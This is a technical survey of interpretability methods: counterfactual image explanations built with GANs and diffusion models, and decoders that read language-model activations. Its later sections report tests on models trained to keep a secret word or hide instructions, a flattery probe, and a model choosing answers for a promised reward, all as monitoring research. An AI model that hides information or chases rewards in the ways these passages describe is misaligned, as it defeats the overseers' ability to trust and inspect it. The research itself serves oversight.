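A direction that adds snow to pictures of cottages shows that the generator can draw snow. It does not show whether a classifier relies on snow to recognize a cottage. An analyst can test this by giving the classifier the pictures from before and after a step. If G turns a code w into a picture and fₖ is the classifier's score for class k, a step of size α along a direction d changes the score by

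fₖ(G(w + αd)) − fₖ(G(w))

If the step also changes the predicted class, the slightly altered picture is called a counterfactual image. Changing pixels directly can also change the prediction, but often through faint noise that means nothing to a person. Changes to a generator's code are more likely to alter something recognizable.

*CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues) searches for such images without a list of directions. It finds the code from which the generator best reproduces a given image, then looks for the nearest code at which the classifier assigns equal probability to two chosen classes and less to all others. When the classes are 4 and 9, the resulting change to a handwritten 4 closes the gap at the top. The method also showed that a network trained to recognize hair colour was using eye colour.

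Comparing scores does not show what the classifier's inner layers represent. A linking network addresses this problem by translating activations into codes. Comparing scores also fails if the generator has no direction for the feature that the classifier uses. StylEx addresses this by training the generator together with the classifier.

### Translating activations into codes

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, connect a classifier to StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a single latent space. Their method leaves both networks unchanged:

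1. They draw codes w and generate a picture from each, 5,000 for each of several classes. The classifier recognizes all of these pictures correctly.
2. They run the pictures through the classifier, usually a ResNet-50, and record the 2,048 activations r of its penultimate layer.
3. They fit a linear regression that predicts the code from the activations: w̃ = Ar + b.
4. To study one unit of the layer, they change its activation, calculate the new code and let the GAN draw it.

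The GAN supplies the codes along with the pictures, so there is no need to search for a photograph's code, and fitting the regression takes little compute. A linear map can work only if the two spaces have a similar structure. Wehrheim and colleagues tested for this similarity with pictures from five randomly chosen classes at a time. Automatic clustering recovered the classes about equally well in both spaces, and pictures that were close together in one space tended to be close in the other.

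They then tested the map on new pictures. They generated a picture from a code, used the map to predict the code from the picture's activations, and generated a second picture from the predicted code. The second picture closely resembled the first, and the predicted codes were significantly closer to the originals than the codes of randomly selected pictures were. This is a fairly easy test if the random pictures can come from other classes, because a map that recovered only the class would pass it. Comparing with other pictures of the same class would be stricter.

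Because the map is linear, raising unit j by an amount δ always shifts the code by δ times the j-th column of A. The linking network therefore gives each unit one direction in the GAN's latent space, the same for every picture. It is tempting to read this direction as what the unit responds to, but the two can differ. Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs ear length e, and the second outputs e + s, the sum of ear length and snout length. The regression recovers both properties exactly:

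e = r₁ and s = r₂ − r₁

| Unit raised by 1 | Change in ear length | Change in snout length | What the unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 | ears only |
| Second | 0 | +1 | ears and snout equally |

The picture for the second unit shows only a longer snout, although the unit responds just as strongly to ears. The picture for the first unit shows a shorter snout, although the unit does not respond to snouts. Each picture still correctly shows the change that would alter its own unit's activation without altering the other's. FeatInv-Viz also alters activations and produces a picture of the result, but it uses a trained diffusion decoder instead of a linear map, so the change need not follow the same direction in every image.

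### Measuring what one unit changes

Looking at pictures for 2,048 units would take too long, so Wehrheim and colleagues automated the comparison. They labelled the body parts of dogs in five pictures per class and trained a small network to find these parts in any generated picture. For each of nine parts, such as ears, eyes and legs, they measure the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, which gives 45 numbers per picture. They also measure how concentrated a unit's effect is. If x lists the changes in k measurements, its sparsity is

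s(x) = (√k − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Take the areas of the nine parts, so that √k = 3. If only the ears change, the ratio is 1 and the sparsity is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. If all nine areas change equally, the ratio is 9 / 3 = 3 and the sparsity is 0. If two areas change, by 3 and 4, the ratio is 7 / 5 = 1.4 and the sparsity is 0.8.

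Most units affected several parts at once, but a few changed very few parts, for example by lengthening the legs, enlarging the eyes or lengthening the ears. The number of these sparse units varied between breeds. Units that mainly affected the snout, ears or head often affected the others too, while effects on the legs and body were more separate. Wehrheim and colleagues interpret this overlap as a sign that single units represent several concepts. Some of the overlap may arise because turning or enlarging a dog's head also changes how much of its ears and snout is visible.

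A high sparsity score doesn't guarantee that a unit represents only one concept. The second unit in the example above would have a perfect score, although it responds to two things. The measure leaves out anything without a label, and it takes the median change over 100 pictures, which hides effects that occur in fewer than half of them. Dividing by ‖x‖₂ also removes the size of the effect, so a barely visible change can count as perfectly sparse.

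To find which units affect the decision, Wehrheim and colleagues ran the classifier on the altered pictures. Some units changed the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average. A few of these mattered for several breeds, and the one shared by the most breeds affected features such as colour and snout length. For Border Collies, no single unit had such an effect. This test depends less on the linear map than the sparsity scores do, because the classifier is run on an actual picture. However, it measures the effect of every change in the picture, including any the GAN added.

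### Crossing the boundary between two classes

The same map can show what happens when many units change together. Starting from the activations r of a pug, for example, Wehrheim and colleagues look for a shift Δr that makes the classifier see a Chihuahua. They minimize

−o_target(r + Δr) + 0.6 · o_orig(r + Δr) − 10 · cos(w̃(r), w̃(r + Δr))

where o_target and o_orig are the scores of the new and the original class, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two predicted codes. ResNet-50 computes its scores linearly from this layer, so the first two terms push every picture of a pug in the same direction. Only the third term depends on the particular dog, and it keeps the new picture similar to the old one. The search ends when the classifier assigns the generated picture to the new class, or after 2,000 steps.

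Along the path from pug to Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily, while brightness stopped changing soon after the class boundary. From Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary. The images just before and after the boundary looked the same, although the class probability changed abruptly. This is unsurprising, since neighbouring points on a smooth path look alike wherever the boundary falls. The trend along the whole path is more informative than the images at the boundary.

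Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that many counterfactual methods add their own image encoder and generator and neglect the classifier's feature space. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the class boundary as a mirror, reflects an image's activations across it and learns to turn activations into images. For a flat boundary n · r + c = 0, where n has length one, the mirror image of activations r is r − 2(n · r + c)n. If the boundary lies at r₁ = 2, the activations (3, 1) become (1, 1). The reflected point is as far from the boundary as the original. Turning the points between them into images shows how the picture changes as the classifier becomes less confident in the original class and then more confident in the other.

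### Training the generator with the classifier

A linking network depends on a GAN that was trained without the classifier. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method that includes the classifier in the GAN's training. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which converts its code w into a separate set of numbers for each layer. These numbers are called style coordinates, and a single one often controls one visible property, such as whether a mouth is open.

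During training, an encoder E turns a photograph x into a code. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's output C(x) and draws a copy x′. The loss has four parts:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic pictures.
- L_reg is a standard part of StyleGAN2 that encourages steps of equal length in the space of codes to change the picture by similar amounts.
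- L_rec rewards accurate copies. It adds up the pixel differences between x and x′, a learned measure of how different they look (LPIPS), and the difference between their codes, ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁.
- L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which is zero if the classifier gives the copy and the original the same probabilities.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog". If the generator's copy gets 85% and 15%, L_cls is about 0.01. If it gets 50% for each, L_cls is about 0.51, even if the copy looks almost perfect. Minimizing L_cls therefore trains the generator to reproduce small details that the classifier needs.

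### Choosing coordinates with AttFind

Training produces thousands of style coordinates, many of which have no effect on the classifier. A procedure called AttFind selects a short list for each class. To explain "dog", it starts with pictures that the classifier does not consider dogs, moves every coordinate up and down in each picture, and records how much the dog score changes. The following invented table shows these changes for four pictures of cats:

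| Change | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears drop | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Mouth opens | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Pupils shrink | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fur gets coarser | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fur gets finer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

We assume that the opposites of the first three changes lower the score, and that AttFind counts a picture as explained if one change raises its score by more than 2.

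1. Coarser fur has the highest average, but finer fur raises the score too. AttFind discards this coordinate because neither direction consistently means "more like a dog".
2. Of the remaining changes, dropping the ears has the highest average, so it comes first on the list. It explains cats 1 and 2, and AttFind removes them.
3. For cats 3 and 4, opening the mouth now has an average of only 0.3, compared with 1.4 for shrinking the pupils. The pupils come second and explain cat 3.
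4. For cat 4, only the mouth is left. It comes third, with an increase of 0.2, and cat 4 remains unexplained.

Removing explained pictures produces a list of features that complement each other, so their order is not a ranking of influence. The mouth comes last here, although it affects cats 1 and 2 almost as strongly as the ears do. A list that stops early can omit an influential feature that overlaps with another, so someone checking a classifier for bias should also look at the effects on all pictures.

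To explain how a classifier labels a single photograph, StylEx can show the coordinates that individually have the largest effects on the classifier's output. If changing one coordinate isn't enough to change the class, StylEx can keep adding the most effective remaining coordinate until the class changes. One leaf went from "sick" to "healthy" only after three coordinates changed.

### Do people recognize the changes, and do they matter?

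Lang and colleagues tested whether people can recognize the selected coordinates. Participants saw two animations of one coordinate and had to pick which of two other animations showed the same coordinate, so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison method, from earlier work on StyleGAN2, takes an ordinary GAN and selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

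| Classifier | Earlier method | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 92% |
| Cats or dogs | 65% | 93% |

Other participants described each coordinate in up to four words. For all but one of StylEx's coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word. For the top coordinate of the age classifier, that word was "glasses". With the earlier method, the descriptions shared a word for fewer than half of the coordinates.

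To find out whether the coordinates matter to the classifier, Lang and colleagues took 1,000 pictures and changed up to ten coordinates in each. They also ran AttFind on an ordinary GAN, which shows how much the special training contributes. These are the shares of pictures whose predicted class changed:

| Classifier | Earlier method | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% | 100% |
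| Perceived age | 17% | 93% | 94% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 15% | 58% | 91% |
| Perceived gender | 14% | 83% | 83% |
| Wild cat species | 12% | 19% | 67% |
| Cats or dogs | 1% | 16% | 25% |

People can recognize coordinates that rarely change a classifier's decision. For the leaf pictures, people recognized the earlier method's coordinates as easily as StylEx's, but the earlier method's coordinates changed the decision for only 15% of the pictures. The tests of layer-selective directions measured only recognition, not whether the directions change a classifier's decision.

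Training the GAN with the classifier made little difference for faces, because an ordinary GAN already had suitable coordinates for AttFind to find. The training was essential for retinal scans, because the ordinary GAN generated only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes were often too few to change the classifier's decision. With 40 changes, StylEx changed the decision for 94% of the images.

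### What the methods explain and what they cost

| | Linking network | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst changes | An activation in the classifier | A style coordinate in the generator |
| What the result explains | How a layer's units relate to visible features | Which visible features affect the output |
| Training for each new classifier | A linear regression | A GAN and an encoder |
| Pictures | Generated ones | Photographs and generated ones |

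StylEx shows that glasses make the classifier more likely to label a person as older, but it doesn't show which layer represents glasses. A linking network relates pictures to a particular layer, but most of the evidence that it works comes from a narrow range of cases. Wehrheim and colleagues trained it on similar classes and say it does not yet work for vision transformers or readily apply to real photographs.

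Both methods have trouble when the generator cannot draw a feature that the classifier uses. The 0% for retinal scans is a better failure than most because the analyst notices it. If the classifier uses two features and the generator can draw only one, changing that one may flip the decision, and the analyst gets no warning that the other is missing. In a linking network, a unit that detects the missing feature will hardly vary across the generated pictures, so the regression has almost no variation from which to learn the unit's direction.

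*CDeepEx* restores details the generator missed by subtracting the generator's best copy from the original image and adding the difference to every picture it tries. The classifier then receives the whole image, but the search still cannot change the part that the generator failed to draw. StylEx does more to solve the problem, because L_cls penalizes a copy that loses the relevant detail.

L_cls rewards any picture that gets the right scores, so the generator could learn to add subtle patterns that affect only this classifier. The other losses discourage this, and the user studies suggest that the visible changes are real, but a coordinate could still combine a visible change with a hidden pattern. Testing the altered pictures on a second classifier with different training would help to detect such patterns, although the second classifier might also not use a feature that the first one does.

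*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) avoids training a generator. Its method, DiffEx, asks a vision-language model for a list of features in groups and subgroups, such as "beard" and "goatee". An existing diffusion-based editor adds each feature to some pictures, and DiffEx keeps the groups with the highest average classifier scores, then tests their subgroups. For example, it found that adding a collar makes a classifier more likely to label a picture as a dog. DiffEx can also handle whole scenes, such as rural and urban places, but like *RankT2I*, it is limited to features that the vision-language model lists and the editor can draw.

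In a study with 35 participants, the changed feature was identified in 88.4% of cases with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. The comparison is unfair to StylEx because participants had to choose the feature's name from four options, and only with DiffEx did they see that name next to the picture. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method produces clearer changes.

### Counterfactual directions in diffusion models

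Early diffusion-based methods searched for a new counterfactual for each image, which is slow. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, DiME, needs about 1,800 denoising steps per image. Finding a direction once and reusing it takes much less computation. This requires a short code with reusable directions, which a diffusion autoencoder provides. Its encoder summarizes the main content of an image in a vector of typically 512 numbers, and a separate noise code stores the remaining details.

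Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, find such a direction from a single image. They make many small random changes to the image's code, record the classifier's scores for the resulting pictures, and train a small network to predict these scores and how different each picture looks from the original. The gradient of this network gives the direction. They need only the classifier's outputs, and they choose the step size separately for each image. A single direction changed the classifier's decision for 96% to 97.5% of face images in tests of perceived age and smiling, and for 75% to 91% of chest X-rays, depending on the condition.

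A direction can flip nearly every decision without representing a single concept. The same age direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. When Sobieski and Biecek searched for directions starting from five different images, the resulting directions had nearly the same success rate but changed the faces in clearly different ways. Each direction shows one way to change the classifier's decision, so none fully explains how the classifier judges age.

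Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, look for several directions because a class can contain several kinds of example. A skin lesion, for instance, may count as malignant because of its colour, its size or its irregular border. Their method has four steps:

1. A diffusion autoencoder encodes the images of the class.
2. K-means clustering divides the codes into groups.
3. A linear classifier learns to recognize each group, and its weights wⱼ give the direction for group j.
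4. To create a counterfactual of type j, the method moves an image's code to z + αwⱼ and decodes it.

To test DifCluE against a known answer, Jain and colleagues merged two groups of face photographs, such as young people and smiling people, into one class. They took images with neither property and moved them along the two directions, and a separate network judged whether the expected properties appeared. To get more directions, an analyst has to retrain DISSECT, the comparison method, but only has to redo the clustering with DifCluE.

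| Merged properties | DifCluE | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|
| Young / smiling | 85% / 87% | 61% / 51% |
| Attractive / eyeglasses | 87% / 75% | 65% / 59% |
| Mouth slightly open / heavy makeup | 73% / 81% | 48% / 61% |

DifCluE was clearly better than DISSECT at separating the merged groups. Other measures were mixed. DifCluE's pictures were more realistic, with an FID of 9.3 compared with 11.0 for DISSECT, but a classifier trained on them reached only 88.1% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 91.9% for one trained on DISSECT's pictures. Jain and colleagues also knew that there were two groups to find, which an analyst usually wouldn't know.

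DifCluE's directions come from class labels and the autoencoder's codes, so they describe the data and not a particular classifier. Even if a network recognized malignant lesions by colour alone, DifCluE would still return a direction for irregular borders. An analyst could link the directions to the network by using its predictions as labels and then checking whether altering a picture along each direction changes the network's decision.

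Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, include such a check in their method, DiDAE. For photographs, they start from a public list of 6,144 directions in CLIP's activation space, which a sparse autoencoder had learned. They approximate the classifier with a linear function P(z) = u · z + b of CLIP's activations z, and keep only the directions that this function uses. Moving along a direction v reaches the boundary after a step of

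δ* = −P(z) / (u · v)

If P(z) = 2 and u · v = −0.5, an image must move 4 units along v to change the class predicted by the linear function. DiDAE moves each image as far along v as real images extend. If that distance is only 3, the predicted class stays the same, and DiDAE skips the direction for this image. Otherwise, DiDAE generates a new image with a diffusion decoder and runs the real classifier on it. DiDAE counts a success only if the class changes and CLIP's activations for the new image shift in the intended direction.

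These checks changed the results considerably. Bender and colleagues selected training pictures so that a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats would learn to rely on jets of water. The linear function predicted 444 class changes for the water-jet direction, and 92 passed both checks. It predicted 309 for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire", but only 4 passed. An analyst using only the linear function would have ranked this direction second. The water-jet direction correctly came first, but the test was favourable because the researchers had used the same direction to select the training pictures.

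The method found a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier relied on a view along railway tracks. Many of the altered pictures showed an empty track, which it classified as a freight car. Retraining on pictures from this direction raised the average accuracy across groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which supports the finding. But the edits often redrew the entire scene, so they isolate the tracks less cleanly than adding only tracks to a picture would. The second check is similarly limited because it confirms that the intended property changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

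DiDAE is also fast, producing about 14 counterfactuals per second on face images, while the strongest gradient-based method produced about one every 50 seconds. Like StylEx, it explains the classifier's output and not its layers. The directions belong to CLIP, but the freight-car classifier uses activations from a different network, DINOv3, so only the classifier's decisions connect the directions to the network under study.

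Oueslati and colleagues remove the need for a link by building the classifier into the diffusion model. Their model, C-VCE, predicts named concepts in its narrowest layer and uses them both to classify the image and to generate it, so switching a concept on or off directly changes the image. This method explains only the built-in classifier, so it cannot replace a post-hoc method for a network already in use.

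## Decoding activations and deriving directions with language models

The generators described so far produce pictures. To explain a language model, researchers can use a second language model to write the examples from which they compute a direction, or to turn activations into text. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. Each vector also depends on the earlier tokens, so it can contain information about much of the preceding text.

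### Directions from pairs of sentences

To get a direction for a concept, researchers compare the activations of sentences that differ only in that concept. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two sentences of pair i, and there are n pairs, the direction is the difference between the two means:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ⁻

*ConEx* performs the same subtraction for images, but someone has to collect the images, whereas a language model can write sentences for almost any concept.

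Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, leave the whole task to HARP, an agent that consists of a language model (GPT-4o-mini) and a few tools. For the concept "gender", with female as the positive side, it works as follows:

1. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for one marked word. For example, a doctor says that "she" will call back in one sentence and that "he" will call back in the other. The professions and sentence structures vary from pair to pair.
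2. A tool runs the 50 sentences through the model under study and returns each marked word's activation at one layer, minus the average activation over a large collection of texts.
3. The agent subtracts the mean of the 25 negative activations from the mean of the 25 positive ones and scales the result to length one.
4. For a new activation a, the agent computes the dot product a · d. A positive score means female, a negative one means male, and the size shows how strongly the activation leans that way.

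The average from step 2 cancels out in step 3, but it sets the zero point in step 4. If the collection of texts leans towards one gender, zero is not midway between the two genders, and a score's sign can be wrong even when the scores rank texts correctly.

One pair of words is not enough to define a concept. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that the change from "king" to "queen" can be from male to female, from words with k to words with q, or from one playing card to the next lower one. Adding "actor" and "actress" helps because the two pairs share only the change of gender. They also scale each pair's difference vector to length one before adding the vectors, so that a pair with a very large difference cannot dominate the result.

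### When the positive sentences are longer

As with the distilled directions for single words, averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share. Suppose the concept is politeness and a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for a polite request and 0 for a blunt one, and the second is the number of words divided by five. Polite requests tend to be longer, so the agent writes polite ones of 15 words and blunt ones of 5. The means are (1, 3) and (0, 1). Their difference is (1, 2), and scaling that to length 1 gives d = (0.45, 0.89). Pairs with equal word counts would have given d = (1, 0).

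| New request | Activations | Score, unequal pairs | Score, equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, 5 words | (1, 1) | 1.34 | 1 |
| Blunt, 5 words | (0, 1) | 0.89 | 0 |
| Polite, 20 words | (1, 4) | 4.02 | 1 |
| Blunt, 20 words | (0, 4) | 3.58 | 0 |

The direction from pairs of unequal length gives a long blunt request a much higher score than a short polite one. It still ranks polite above blunt when the lengths match, so a test on texts of equal length would not reveal the problem. Making the blunt sentence longer in half of the pairs would help, but writing 2,500 pairs instead of 25 would not if the polite sentence were always longer.

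HARP's rule of changing only one word prevents this error for gender. The rule is harder to follow for a concept such as references to JSON, a data format, because swapping a single word can't add or remove the concept. Length can also affect the score of a whole text, because HARP uses the highest dot product of any token, and a longer text has more tokens that might score high by chance.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP's directions on ten concepts in Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. "Hard negatives" are texts on the same topic without the concept, such as code that handles data but doesn't mention JSON.

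| Method | All negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.704 | 0.693 |

HARP loses little on the hard negatives, which suggests that its directions capture more than the topic. However, these figures are imprecise because each concept had only two to eight hard negatives. The directions were less successful at changing what the model writes. When Balasubramanian and Feizi added them to the activations during generation, a judge rated the presence of the concept at 0.78 out of 2, compared with 0.42 for the sparse autoencoder. Stronger steering made the text less fluent.

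### Decoders that answer questions

An activation oracle, the second method in the table, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Two precursors, Patchscopes and LatentQA, date from 2024. In Patchscopes, the analyst gives a second model an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", replaces one token's activation with an activation from the model under study, and lets the second model complete the sentence. This needs no training if both models are the same. LatentQA trains the second model, called the decoder, on questions with known answers. For example, if hidden instructions tell a chatbot to talk like a pirate, the decoder receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about the chatbot's tone.

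Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

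h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v = (3, 4), the method adds (6, 8). It also adds (6, 8) for v = (30, 40), so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds: LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no questions about texts (for instance, whether a review is positive), and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the tokens the activations came from. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can be used. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

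Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle, which had not been trained on activations from such models, named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. For models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method without access to activations.

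Balasubramanian and Feizi report 80% for an oracle on the same Taboo models. The two figures are not comparable because they gave the oracle a single activation from the start of the reply instead of the whole sequence, and accepted related words such as "music" for "song". HARP reached 73% by looking up the ten most similar activations in a database of 26 million and inferring the word from the texts they came from. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the oracle's advantage comes largely from retrieval. Their result shows that a lookup can nearly match the oracle on this task, but it doesn't establish that the oracle retrieves answers in the same way.

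### Does the decoder read the activation or guess?

A decoder can give a fluent answer that does not come from the activation itself. It may reconstruct the input text and answer from that, in which case the analyst could have read the text instead. It may also answer from what it learned in training, much as a diffusion model can draw a bird's feathers without any information about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for both problems.

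Earlier studies evaluated decoders with questions such as which currency a country uses. The same model, given the text and the question but no activations, did at least as well as the decoders. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 accuracy without activations, compared with 0.64 for a LatentQA decoder and 0.38 for Patchscopes. Ministral 8B averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 and 0.27. Accuracy on these questions therefore cannot show whether a decoder reads anything beyond the text.

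Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of layer 15. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text also averaged about 0.64. This shows that reconstructing the text internally would be enough to explain the LatentQA decoders' score, but it does not prove that they do so.

For a stricter test, they invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. The decoder, which had never seen the biographies, received activations from that model. In one version of the data, the attributes fit the names, so that a person with an Italian name might come from Italy. In another, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes. In the last, they made up the names and attributes themselves. These are the accuracies for country of origin:

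| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LatentQA decoder scored 0.72 only when the attributes fit the names. When it received activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it guessed from the names. The zeros for made-up attributes are weaker evidence, because a decoder can hardly output a word it has never encountered.

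Finally, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by training the decoder on made-up biographies and giving it activations from a model that had never seen them. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, depending on the method and attribute. The decoder had probably learned at most ten possible answers per attribute, so some of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Whether guessed or learned, the correct answers came from the decoder, since the model under study didn't know the biographies.

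### Tests that the text alone should not pass

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had not seen the biographies either, so these results are modest evidence that they extracted some information from the activations. Some of the gain might come from learning to give short, plausible answers. Testing the oracles with another person's activations would measure how much of the gain this explains.

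A low score is also hard to interpret. The models trained on the biographies answered over 80% of direct questions about them correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not represent the facts in a stable form. The oracle itself can also fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles trained on the activations of fine-tuned models.

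*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) made the training questions harder to answer from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only, and the question should be hard to answer from that part's text. On the paper's benchmark, where guessing scores 0, this change raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310. Using several layers, the model's own writing as training data, and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435.

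In one of the benchmark's tests, the oracle receives activations for identical tokens in different contexts. For example, "It was cold" might follow a story about soup or one about winter. If the oracle's answers differ meaningfully, it must be using more than those three words. But it could still be reconstructing the earlier text, since the activations depend on that text.

Bauer and colleagues also trained a control model on the same task, giving it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle in an early run, which they do not consider strong evidence. The control was a copy of the model under study, so it could compute the same activations from the text. If the result holds, an oracle adds little to monitoring when the analyst has the text, but it can still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

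How analysts use the oracle also affects the results. On a test for flattery, an oracle scored 50% because it nearly always answered "no", but its relative preference for "yes" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Repeating a question helps identify guesses. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases, they were right 94.3% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) likewise found that agreement among 20 answers was the best guide to the reliability of free-text answers, while asking the oracle for a numerical confidence was useless.

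### Descriptions that must reproduce the activation

A question can suggest its own answer. If an analyst asks whether a model believed that a user was Russian, an oracle may output "yes" because it sounds plausible. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to write a text from the activation without seeing the question, and another to answer the question from that text. This prevents the question from influencing how the activation is decoded, but the method still aims to reconstruct the input text.

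Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions. Their method is an autoencoder whose code is ordinary text. A verbalizer V turns an activation a into a description z, and a reconstructor R turns z back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training minimizes the average of

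‖a − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer uses reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error cannot be backpropagated through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Both models first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

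The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if R always outputs the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. This share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The reconstructor can also produce directions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and computed

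d = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

With a large enough multiple of d added to the activation, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". About half of the attempts worked.

In this case, d might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment is more convincing. The model had to give an odd number but was told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not tell the model which number to write. An edit can still go wrong as a badly matched pair of sentences can, for example by also changing the tone.

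### A good reconstruction can contain false claims

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, such as invented quotations. Claims about the text's general theme and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to tell whether an individual claim is true.

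*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this follows from the training objective, which requires a description to show which activation it belongs to but not what that activation does in the model. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the argument. A scoring model given a description picked the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases (chance is 2.5%). But inserting a false claim into a description increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees when the description of a different activation was used.

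Quoting the input is another way to get a good reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a version of the autoencoder that reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full autoencoder, so much of the score could be achieved without a description.

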